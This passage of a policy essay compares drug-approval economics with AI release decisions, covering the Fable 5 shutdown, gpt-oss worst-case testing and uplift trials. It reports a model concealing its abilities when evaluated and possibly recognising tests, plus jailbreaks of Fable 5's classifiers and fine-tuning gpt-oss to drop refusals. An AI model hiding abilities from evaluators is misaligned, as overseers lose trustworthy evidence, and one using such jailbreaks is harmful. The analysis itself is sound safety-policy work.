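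Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an agency with the power to block models. Of these proposals, his most directly gives someone other than the developer the power to say no. One objection is that Anthropic could benefit, because a company that already has a large safety staff can meet an agency's demands more easily than a new competitor can. Another objection, familiar from drug regulation, is that officials tend to delay too much, because the public blames them for the harm done by a product they allowed and rarely notices the good that a delayed product would have done. An agency that can only allow or block also couldn't make the two recommendations in between, which were the ones that suited GPT-6 Astra. To make them, it would need the power to set conditions and a way to punish developers who ignored them.

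Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has called for AI to be approved the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. Under that system, a company can give a new drug to people in research trials but cannot sell it until it has shown the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. The same rule for AI would move the burden of proof from the government to the developer, and Astra would have stayed with its testers until somebody outside OpenAI was satisfied.

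The main difficulty is deciding what the developer must prove. The FDA approves a drug for a named condition, and a trial can show whether it works for that condition. Astra writes code, builds spreadsheets and answers questions on almost anything, and OpenAI began using it to run always-on agents within four weeks of release. Nobody could collect enough evidence to approve it for every purpose, while approval for one purpose at a time would be hard to enforce, because anyone can put the model to a new use by typing a different request. Trials that last years would also outlast the models they tested. An American agency could not stop a foreign developer from releasing a similar model abroad.

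## Releases that can be withdrawn and releases that cannot: Claude Fable 5 and gpt-oss

Approval with research is useful only if someone can act on the results. The developer of a hosted model, such as GPT-6 Astra, can do so by withdrawing the model. A government can also force a withdrawal, as the US government did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5, another hosted model, three days after its release. Neither OpenAI nor a government can withdraw gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI published in August 2025, because anyone can copy, run and alter their trained parameters.

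### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking, along with many harmless ones.

Researchers at Amazon got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model without a licence. The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern,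 according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody that day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It ran the same exploit task on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after they lost it. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for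 later models.

The episode shows that a hosted model can be taken off the market within hours, and on little evidence. The government has published no technical case, and on 23 July Rasser still found it unclear whether anyone had independently checked Amazon's claims. If Anthropic's account is right, the shutdown led to a narrow improvement in one safeguard. Rasser would match the remedy to the finding, such as a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak. He would let an agency begin a 72-hour emergency review when a threat is acute, and require it to justify any restriction in writing within 30 days.

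Users bore part of the loss. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most people lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best alternative, but some lost more. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, depends on Anthropic's models and has developers in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A plaintiff has reason to describe its losses in strong terms, but a small firm that builds on one model has more at stake than a casual user.

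Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a subscription between 9 and 14 June. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that some American customers said they had not received refunds, while customers in the European Union could rely on a 14-day right to cancel. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, a problem that continued after the model came back.

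The Next Web reports that the shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute's access to both models while it was evaluating them. The withdrawal, made on safety grounds, therefore stopped one of the studies that could have shown whether it was justified. By contrast, a health system that stops paying for a drug can still let a trial of it continue.

### What a shutdown leaves behind

Even a perfect shutdown prevents only future use. Users of Fable 5, like those of Astra, would still know about any flaw they had found. Answers already saved or published remained, as did any jailbreak method that people had shared.

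A developer can also train its own model on answers collected from a rival's, a technique called distillation. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had done this with Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. @IT's *AIにもサプライチェーン管理が必要？* (2026) reported that he gave no source or technical grounds, and in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, AI researchers pointed to the lack of evidence.

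The dates are weak evidence for the allegation. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5 came out, and Fable 5 was offline for 19 of those days. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May.

The general worry has better support. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude models by February 2026. If that is true, a shutdown could have stopped Moonshot from collecting more answers but could not have recovered the ones it already had.

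### OpenAI tests the worst case before publishing

OpenAI had planned to publish its open-weight models in mid-July 2025. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed them indefinitely to run more safety tests, explaining that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August. The larger model can run on a single high-end graphics processor.

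OpenAI released gpt-oss with a study by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Testing only the version a developer ships reveals little about the risks of an open-weight release, because users can retrain the model to drop its refusals. The researchers therefore acted as a skilled, well-funded attacker. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it practised on hacking puzzles in a coding environment.

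They compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. It did worse than o3, which was itself below the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for both fields. It was perhaps slightly better than the other open-weight models in biology, but it was not a substantial advance overall. OpenAI said the findings contributed to its decision to publish.

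The gpt-oss delay is probably the closest frontier AI has come to an only-in-research recommendation that ended in approval. OpenAI postponed the release by about three weeks and kept the weights in-house while it answered a stated question. It had not fixed a new release date, so a bad answer could have changed the outcome.

The study measured what a determined attacker could do with the training methods and tools of summer 2025, but its findings had to hold for every later year too. The weights will still be available when attackers have better methods, or a stronger model to use alongside gpt-oss. Within two weeks of the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell, had published a version of the smaller model with much of its safety training undone. He meant no harm, but nobody could have stopped him if he had. Unlike a drug committee, which can reconsider a drug if it learns something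 new in the third year, OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights.

Leading Chinese open-weight models match closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to UK AI Security Institute research cited by NDTV. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its K3 model by 27 July 2026. It conceded that K3 fell short of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but claimed that it beat the other leading models on benchmarks. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few people could run it at home, but a company or a government could.

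### The invented drug, approved for good

The invented drug from the opening section shows how a permanent approval changes the calculation. The patients, the odds and the two-year trial are the same as before.

Suppose NICE can never withdraw an approval. Plain approval is still worth 4,000 QALYs. Approval with research now gives every patient the drug whatever the trial finds, so it is worth 4,000 less the trial's cost of 200, or 3,800. The only-in-research option is still worth 4,600, because NICE approves nothing until it has the result.

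| Recommendation | NICE can withdraw approval (QALYs) | NICE can never withdraw approval (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Approval with research | 5,400 | 3,800 |
| Only in research | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |

Approval with research goes from the best to the worst of the three options that give patients the drug. The trial can no longer change the decision, so the 200 QALYs given up for it bring no benefit. Irrecoverable costs had a similar effect in the first section, but there NICE lost money, whereas here it loses the power to withdraw approval.

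Waiting gains a net 600 QALYs over plain approval. It loses 800 because patients in the first two years go without treatment, and the trial takes another 200. But it removes the 0.4 chance of harming 80,000 later patients by 0.05 QALYs each, an expected gain of 1,600. Each further year of trial loses another 600, so a three-year trial has no advantage over plain approval.

Most real cases fall between the two columns. Let r be the share of the later harm that somebody can still prevent after a bad result. Approval with research is worth 3,800 + 1,600r, which is better than plain approval when r is above one-eighth and better than waiting when r is above one-half. For a hosted model, r should be close to 1 where the harm requires continued access, and lower where users can still cause harm with what they learned.

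### Defenders and the next release

Supporters of open weights can answer that r isn't zero for open weights either. Nobody can recall a published model, but software makers can use later evidence to decide what to patch, and security teams can use it to decide what to look for. In the example, a warning that lets doctors prevent half of the later harm makes permanent approval with research exactly as good as waiting. A similar benefit is plausible in cybersecurity, since defenders can use the same model to find the same flaws.

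How quickly defenders can act probably matters more than whether they are told. Everybody gets an open-weight model on the same day, so attackers have a head start for as long as it takes to write and install a patch. OpenAI's staged release of Astra gave defenders some of that time in advance.

The other answer is that evidence from general use informs the next release. An only-in-research study also informs it, so the argument depends on what can be learned only from general use. To make up the 800 QALYs between 3,800 and 4,600, the lessons from general use would have to be worth 800 QALYs more than the trial's. Spread over ten later drugs, that is 80 QALYs each, which is quite possible.

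I doubt it for open weights because the developer can't see how people use the model. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so it could study and respond to jailbreaks. OpenAI has no such records from people who run gpt-oss on their own machines and must rely on what they choose to publish.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the logic of the example in the 1970s, using decisions about land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered a planner who can develop a wild area now or leave it alone. Development is permanent, and better information about the benefits will arrive later. They showed that leaving the land alone has a value beyond what it yields in the meantime, because the planner can still choose either option when the information arrives. This holds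 even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

In the invented drug example, this option value is the 1,600 QALYs of avoided harm. Neither result implies that waiting is always right, since the option may be worth less than the benefits given up to keep it. Both also assume that the information arrives whatever the planner does.

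*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a company deciding whether to install an AI system. Tewari, who works for a venture investor, gives the company three choices: deploy now, run a pilot, or wait. If deploying costs 10 and is equally likely to pay back 8 or 14, committing now gains 1 on average. Waiting to learn the payback, and deploying only if it is 14, gains 2 on average. If the payback is instead 4 or 18, committing now still gains 1 on average, but waiting gains 4.

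More uncertainty therefore makes waiting more attractive without making the investment worse. A pilot has the same advantage, but it is better than waiting only when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. This condition closely resembles the sixth of the York group's seven questions. Tewari assumes two periods, a company indifferent to risk, and no competitors. The last assumption is the least plausible for companies that build frontier models.

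### Learning by waiting and learning by use

What a developer should do depends heavily on where the evidence comes from, and economists who have modelled AI adoption disagree about it.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about a new technology's dangers over time, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many people use it, and that after a disaster some industries can't go back to the old technology. Under these assumptions, the best policy is gradual adoption that usually speeds up. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly.

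Joshua Gans's *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) instead assumes that regulators learn about harms from real use. Slower adoption then slows learning, and the argument for delay mostly becomes an argument for faster adoption, so that problems appear early enough to fix. Gans finds this argument stronger when adoption is reversible, so it applies better to Fable 5 than to gpt-oss, which cannot be withdrawn.

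Both assumptions are partly true. Without a release, OpenAI learned what a retrained gpt-oss could do, but it could not have learned which misuses people would actually attempt.

Suppose, in the drug example, that the trial can run only where the drug is in routine use, and that approval is permanent. NICE then cannot choose "only in research", and approving the drug for everyone is worth 4,000 QALYs. It could instead approve the drug in one region with a tenth of the patients and decide about the rest two years later. The region yields 400 QALYs. Elsewhere, the 72,000 patients who fall ill after the trial gain an average of 0.06 QALYs each, or 4,320 together. After subtracting the cost of the trial, the total is 4,520 QALYs, so NICE does best by committing as few patients as the trial needs.

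### A speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and learns both from scaling and from the passage of time. A regulator wants to influence the firm but doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. The regulator could use taxes, fixed caps, or any other payment scheme that depends on what the firm has done so far.

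They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can scale in each period, which the regulator revises as it gets new information. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the scaling itself, using only what it knows.

The proof is long, but the idea is fairly simple. If the firm wants to go faster than the ceiling allows, it stops at the ceiling, and the result is what the regulator would have chosen anyway. If the firm goes slower, it must have a reason, such as bad news that the regulator hasn't seen. By assumption, the firm cares less about harms than society does, or gains more from success, so news bad enough to slow the firm would worry society at least as much. Either way, the regulator does no worse on average than if it had run the technology itself, and no other scheme can guarantee it more in the worst case. The ceiling is also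 the only scheme with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway, provided the scale can take only a finite number of values.

The result needs several assumptions:

- The technology turns out to be either beneficial or harmful, and nobody can scale it back down.
- The firm knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The regulator can see how far the firm has scaled and can enforce the cap completely.
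- There is one firm.

An earlier paper by the same economists, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), explains why a cap does better than a tax. Under a simple tax on research, each month without a disaster may make a firm slightly more confident, always just enough to continue, when a regulator with the same beliefs would have stopped. The resulting losses can be unlimited. A cap prevents this because the firm must stop there, however optimistic it is.

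Hosted models can be scaled back, as Fable 5 was, so for them the assumption of irreversibility is too strong and the cap is stricter than it needs to be. The assumption is nearly exact for open weights. But publishing weights takes a technology from a few users to potentially everyone in an afternoon, so any limit on how fast it spreads would have to apply before publication. For example, the developer might first offer the model through its own servers, then let vetted groups hold the weights, and publish them last. OpenAI published both sizes of gpt-oss at once.

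Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the defenders' argument. In their model, a harmful technology can become safe over time as people find ways to reduce the harm, and they assume this happens no faster at a large scale than at a small one. A speed limit is still the best policy under these assumptions, now partly because it gives defenders more time.

### Drugs are hard to withdraw too

Medical approvals are harder to reverse than the left-hand column of the table suggests. In February 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer that had spread. In the supporting trial, adding the drug to chemotherapy delayed the cancer's progression by about five and a half months but did not clearly lengthen lives. This was approval with research, because the manufacturer, Genentech, had to submit further trials. Those trials found shorter delays and no gain in survival,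 and the drug can cause severe bleeding and bowel perforation.

In July 2010 the FDA's advisers voted 12 to 1 to remove breast cancer from bevacizumab's approved uses. Genentech contested the decision, some patients pleaded to keep the drug, and the FDA did not revoke the approval until November 2011. Doctors could still prescribe bevacizumab for breast cancer after that, because it stayed on sale for other cancers. European regulators looked at much the same evidence and kept one of their breast cancer approvals.

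Sixteen months passed between the vote on bevacizumab and the revocation. In the invented example, each year's delay in withdrawing a bad drug loses 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 QALYs, or 200 after allowing for the 0.4 chance that the drug is bad. A sixteen-month delay therefore loses about 270 QALYs, which leaves approval with research at roughly 5,130, still well ahead of waiting. The delay would have to reach four years to erase that advantage. The bevacizumab withdrawal was slow and painful, but it doesn't make approval with research a mistake.

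Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours, which makes a hosted model easier to withdraw than a drug, at least when a government insists. An open-weight model such as gpt-oss is much harder to withdraw, because a copy needs no further supply from OpenAI. A patient on bevacizumab needs a new dose every few weeks, and only the manufacturer can supply it, so regulators and insurers can always restrict later doses.

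### If a rival publishes the same thing

The case for waiting assumed that nobody else would supply the drug. Suppose instead that a rival will launch an identical drug after a year whatever NICE decides, that everyone will get it, and that nobody can withdraw it. Waiting then gives up the first year's 400 QALYs and spends the equivalent of another 200 on a trial that can't change who gets the drug. Waiting is therefore worth 3,400 QALYs, against 4,000 for approving at once. If the rival's launch is uncertain, waiting is better only when the probability of a launch is below one-half.

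OpenAI made a version of this argument when it compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. If equally capable weights are already public, releasing another set adds little danger. That seems sound to me for this one release in August 2025.

The rule is much less safe when a whole industry follows it. If every developer may publish a model slightly more capable than the best one already public, each release passes the test and the total increase has no limit. No developer compares the newest model with a world in which the earlier ones had stayed private. One developer can't fix this by holding back, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's model leaves the problem out because it has only a single firm. They say that where to set a limit, who should set it and how to enforce it are still questions for democratic debate.

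Restricting only the models that can be withdrawn may make things worse. Critics said that the Fable 5 shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Rasser worries that each unpredictable interruption gives customers a reason to switch to a cheaper Chinese model. Nobody has measured how many did so in June. If any switched to open-weight models running on their own computers, the US government can't turn those models off the way it turned off Fable 5.

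## Randomized trials of AI: laboratory novices and software developers

The invented drug had a two-year trial that settled whether it worked. AI has some randomized trials too. Researchers have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI in education, software development and political persuasion. Safety researchers usually call this kind of experiment an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who have run such studies.

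These trials answer narrow questions, such as whether a chatbot helps a beginner grow cells. They can't show whether a model will one day contribute to an epidemic. Trials on some ordinary questions were easy to run two years ago but are now very hard to run.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI and hands-on biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked four hours a day in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and the AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the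 safety classifiers switched off. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search results.

The five tasks together imitate the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure tiny volumes accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had made them. The primary endpoint, the result the researchers had committed in advance to judge the trial by, was success at all three middle tasks.

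Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success much rarer or much more common.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people finished, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. The model estimated that beginners were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

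The chat logs suggest some reasons for the small gain. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences wrong, and beginners couldn't spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube above any single chatbot, probably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to hold a pipette. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph. A more experienced user might have got more from the same models, so the result is a poor basis for estimating the worst case.

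The trial was also too small for the success rates it observed. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

### What a larger trial would have been worth

If the true effect is at the bottom of the interval, 0.74, AI slows beginners down, and filters that block biology questions hinder researchers without stopping any beginners. If it is at the top, AI more than doubles a beginner's chance at each task. A developer could reasonably choose stricter or looser filters depending on which is true. Some decisions, such as withdrawing the models altogether, would need a fivefold effect to justify them, and the trial largely ruled out an effect that large for the models and users it tested.

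Whether a bigger trial would have been worth its cost depends on how uplift translates into harm, which forecasters have guessed at. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, which fell to 0.2% when they learned the results. If a later trial found a fivefold uplift, they would put the risk at 0.7%.

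No published analysis seems to have valued a larger trial, so this calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that an outbreak costs $1 trillion and that doubling beginners' success adds a quarter of the rise in yearly risk that forecasters attached to a fivefold increase. Doubling success then adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, or $1 billion a year in expected damage. The calculation also assumes that stricter filters would prevent all of this damage and would cost $300 million a year in blocked legitimate work. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 implies roughly a 13% chance that AI at least doubles success, so the filters' expected benefit is $130 million a year. That is less than they cost, so a developer who relied on the existing trial would leave them out.

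Now suppose a new trial has a 90% chance of detecting a doubling and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A positive result would make the filters worth adding. Its EVSI, the expected gain from that particular study, is

0.13 × 0.9 × $700 million − 0.87 × 0.05 × $300 million ≈ $69 million

for each year that the result still applies. Running another trial of the original size, with its 36% chance of detecting a doubling, would be worth about $20 million a year. The better trial would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, put its cost at $1.9 million in a post for METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. If costs rose in line with the number of participants, the larger trial would cost about $11 million.

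The trial has value only if filters cost between about $15 million and $730 million a year. Below that range, the developer should keep them even after a negative result, and above it, even a positive result would not justify them. The forecasts behind the $1 billion are also uncertain. In the first survey, the middle half of respondents gave outbreak risks from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. Under that rule the larger trial would need nearly twice as many people, which would make it harder to afford. The stricter level is sensible for a scientific claim that others will build on, and the guidelines also call for reporting effect sizes as well as statistical significance. But Claxton's argument about drugs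 applies to the decision itself, so a developer that has to set its filters this month should set them by expected benefit, whether or not the result is statistically significant.

### Developers who would not work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first randomized trial of programmers. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

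METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

But METR (2026) published these figures in February with a warning that they were unreliable. More developers were refusing to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from joining, though METR mainly blames their rising expectations of AI.

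The missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most, so their absence biases the result downwards. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on a third of a developer's tasks and 10% on the rest, and all the tasks are equally long. The true average saving is about 27%. If the developer keeps the first group out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

This is the problem behind the York group's fourth question, whether the study could still go ahead after approval. METR's second trial did go ahead, but with an unrepresentative set of people and tasks. That may be worse than no trial, because a reader who sees only the 4% figure could mistake it for a reliable estimate. NICE can restrict a drug to use in research, but nobody could do that for coding assistants, which spread because developers liked them.

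METR listed six alternatives. It could run shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, or go back to giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could assign developers rather than tasks to work with or without AI, but that would make refusals to take part a bigger problem. The other three, which don't use randomization, are records of how developers use AI, questionnaires, and tests of what AI agents can do alone.

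METR first tried a survey, which 349 technical workers answered between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, and three times as fast. METR (2026) doubts that the gains were this large. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that mistake, reported the smallest gains of any group.

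Usage records cover far more people than trials do. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that the analytics company Faros followed 22,000 developers and found that individual gains persisted into May 2026, while time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents grew several times faster than the gains. A trial that timed single tasks would have missed these changes. But teams that adopted AI heavily may already have differed from the others.

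METR also expects randomized trials to become more expensive as working without AI becomes more burdensome, which is a reason to run a trial early, before a tool has spread. METR ran its first trial this early, but the finding that AI slows experienced developers down was probably out of date within a year.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

Health economists met this problem when they calculated the value of research, because they had to decide how many years of future patients to count as benefiting. *The Half-Life of Truth* (Philips, Claxton and Palmer, 2008) criticised analysts for picking seemingly arbitrary horizons, such as ten or twenty years. The horizon stands in for the changes in technology, prices and knowledge that will eventually make a study irrelevant, and the paper proposed modelling those changes directly. In these models, the value of resolving all the uncertainty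 in the decision could rise or fall over time, but the value of the particular facts that current research can establish tended to fall.

The fall is steep for AI. The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, 180 days later. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and Righetti counts four new frontier models during the trial. By the time the paper came out, all three companies had a newer generation of models.

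The $69 million in the illustration was for each year the result applies. Suppose the result loses half its relevance every few months from the day the trial begins. The table compares releasing the results after two months, as soon as the laboratory work ends, with releasing them after eight, as happened here.

| Relevance halves every | Results after 2 months | Results after 8 months |
|---|---|---|
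| 12 months | $89 million | $63 million |
| 6 months | $40 million | $20 million |
| 3 months | $16 million | $4 million |

A trial that costs $11 million is still worthwhile in five of the six cases. In the last case, it is not worthwhile because of the six months of analysis and writing. A trial with 880 participants would probably also take longer to run than one with 153.

Some of the trial's findings should last longer. Experts had disagreed about how many beginners could do this work without AI, and 6.6% is now a baseline for later trials, although an internet without AI summaries is already an artificial comparison. Forecasters also treated the result as evidence about later models. After seeing it, they expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

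Nobody seems to have published such a repeat. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relies on Hong and colleagues for evidence of what beginners can do at the bench. It compares their result with a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, where beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The gap suggests that beginners struggle more with handling cells and equipment than with understanding what to do. An earlier pilot with ten volunteers, which Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, also suggests this, because the AI confused people by inventing details of the laboratory's equipment.

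The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes the newest uplift trial, a small one in which beginners planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with the help of either Reflection's Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The comparison is closer to drug appraisal than Hong's is, since NICE compares a new drug with the treatment that patients already get, and a would-be attacker in late 2026 already has Kimi K3. Like any such comparison, however, it could show no difference between two models that are both dangerous. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

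Righetti would address the mismatch in timing by running a large trial about every six months instead of trying to test every model. Each trial would check whether the quick computer-based tests that developers run on each new model still predict what people can do. He also suggests a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting participants and add each new model as it appears. Platform trials in medicine similarly let researchers add drugs to a study already under way. Sharing the fixed costs of recruitment and equipment would help, but Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, since four people spent more than a year on the first trial.

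He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, which rules out open-weight models. He also warns that safeguards take months to build, so developers should have them ready before a trial shows they are necessary.

### When the model may recognise the test

A frontier model may behave differently in a trial than outside it if it detects signs that it is being tested and adjusts its answers. A tablet's chemistry is the same in both settings. Patients in a drug trial may behave differently because doctors are watching, and researchers deal with that by giving everyone identical-looking pills.

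The most recent evidence is more about whether models can hide their abilities than about how often they do. GPT-6 Astra could hide its abilities in an evaluation when OpenAI's testers told it to. How often a model does this without instructions is much harder to measure, because successful concealment looks like a real inability. A related difficulty is that OpenAI's planted-target test and the UK AI Security Institute's simulations gave conflicting results. The two tests differed in many ways, so the conflict does not prove that Astra recognised either as a test, but its good behaviour in one clearly did not carry over to the other.

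Concealment lowers the value of a trial because it makes a reassuring result weaker evidence that the model is safe. In the illustration, if there is a 50% chance that a model able to double beginners' success would hide that ability, the larger trial's value falls from $69 million to $28 million a year. If the chance is above about 84%, the trial is worth nothing to the decision, because a positive result is too likely to be a false alarm.

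A model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested in a human trial than in an automated test. Hong's participants sent an average of 23 messages a day, which included photographs of their own cells and beginners' mistakes, and few of those conversations would have looked like a test. Records of ordinary use, like those OpenAI collects on Astra, involve no test for the model to recognise, but they lack a control group.

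### A catastrophe cannot be the endpoint

Drug trials measure either the outcome that matters, such as death, or another outcome thought to predict it. Researchers cannot measure a rare disaster directly in a trial. Even at the forecasters' higher figure of 0.7% a year, a large human-caused outbreak would be expected only about once in 143 years, and researchers would have no second world without the model for comparison. Drug regulators find rare side effects by monitoring large numbers of patients after approval, but nobody can accept an epidemic as a way to discover a model's risks.

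An uplift trial measures a surrogate, a result that stands in for the one that matters. Surrogates can mislead, as delayed tumour growth did for bevacizumab. The link from laboratory skill to outbreak is weaker than the link from tumour growth to death, and it rests on judgement. Parry and colleagues' respondents thought five times as many successful beginners would mean only about twice the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

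Supporters of the method can reply that drug appraisal doesn't insist on randomized trials either, since NICE accepts that other kinds of evidence can be robust. It accepted routine data on the contouring tools, but it wanted a comparison with unaided clinicians for the chest X-ray software, because only that could show whether the software had caused clinicians to miss cancers.

The same distinction helps with AI. OpenAI needed no control group to show that Astra could break out of a browser's protections, because a working attack was enough to prove it. But whether AI makes a beginner more dangerous depends on what that person would have done without it. Surveys, usage records and computer-based tests can narrow the range of plausible answers, but their results need to be checked against other evidence. For laboratory work, the only large check so far used models from the summer of 2025.

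## Counting the effects of AI in life-years: Bostrom's calculation

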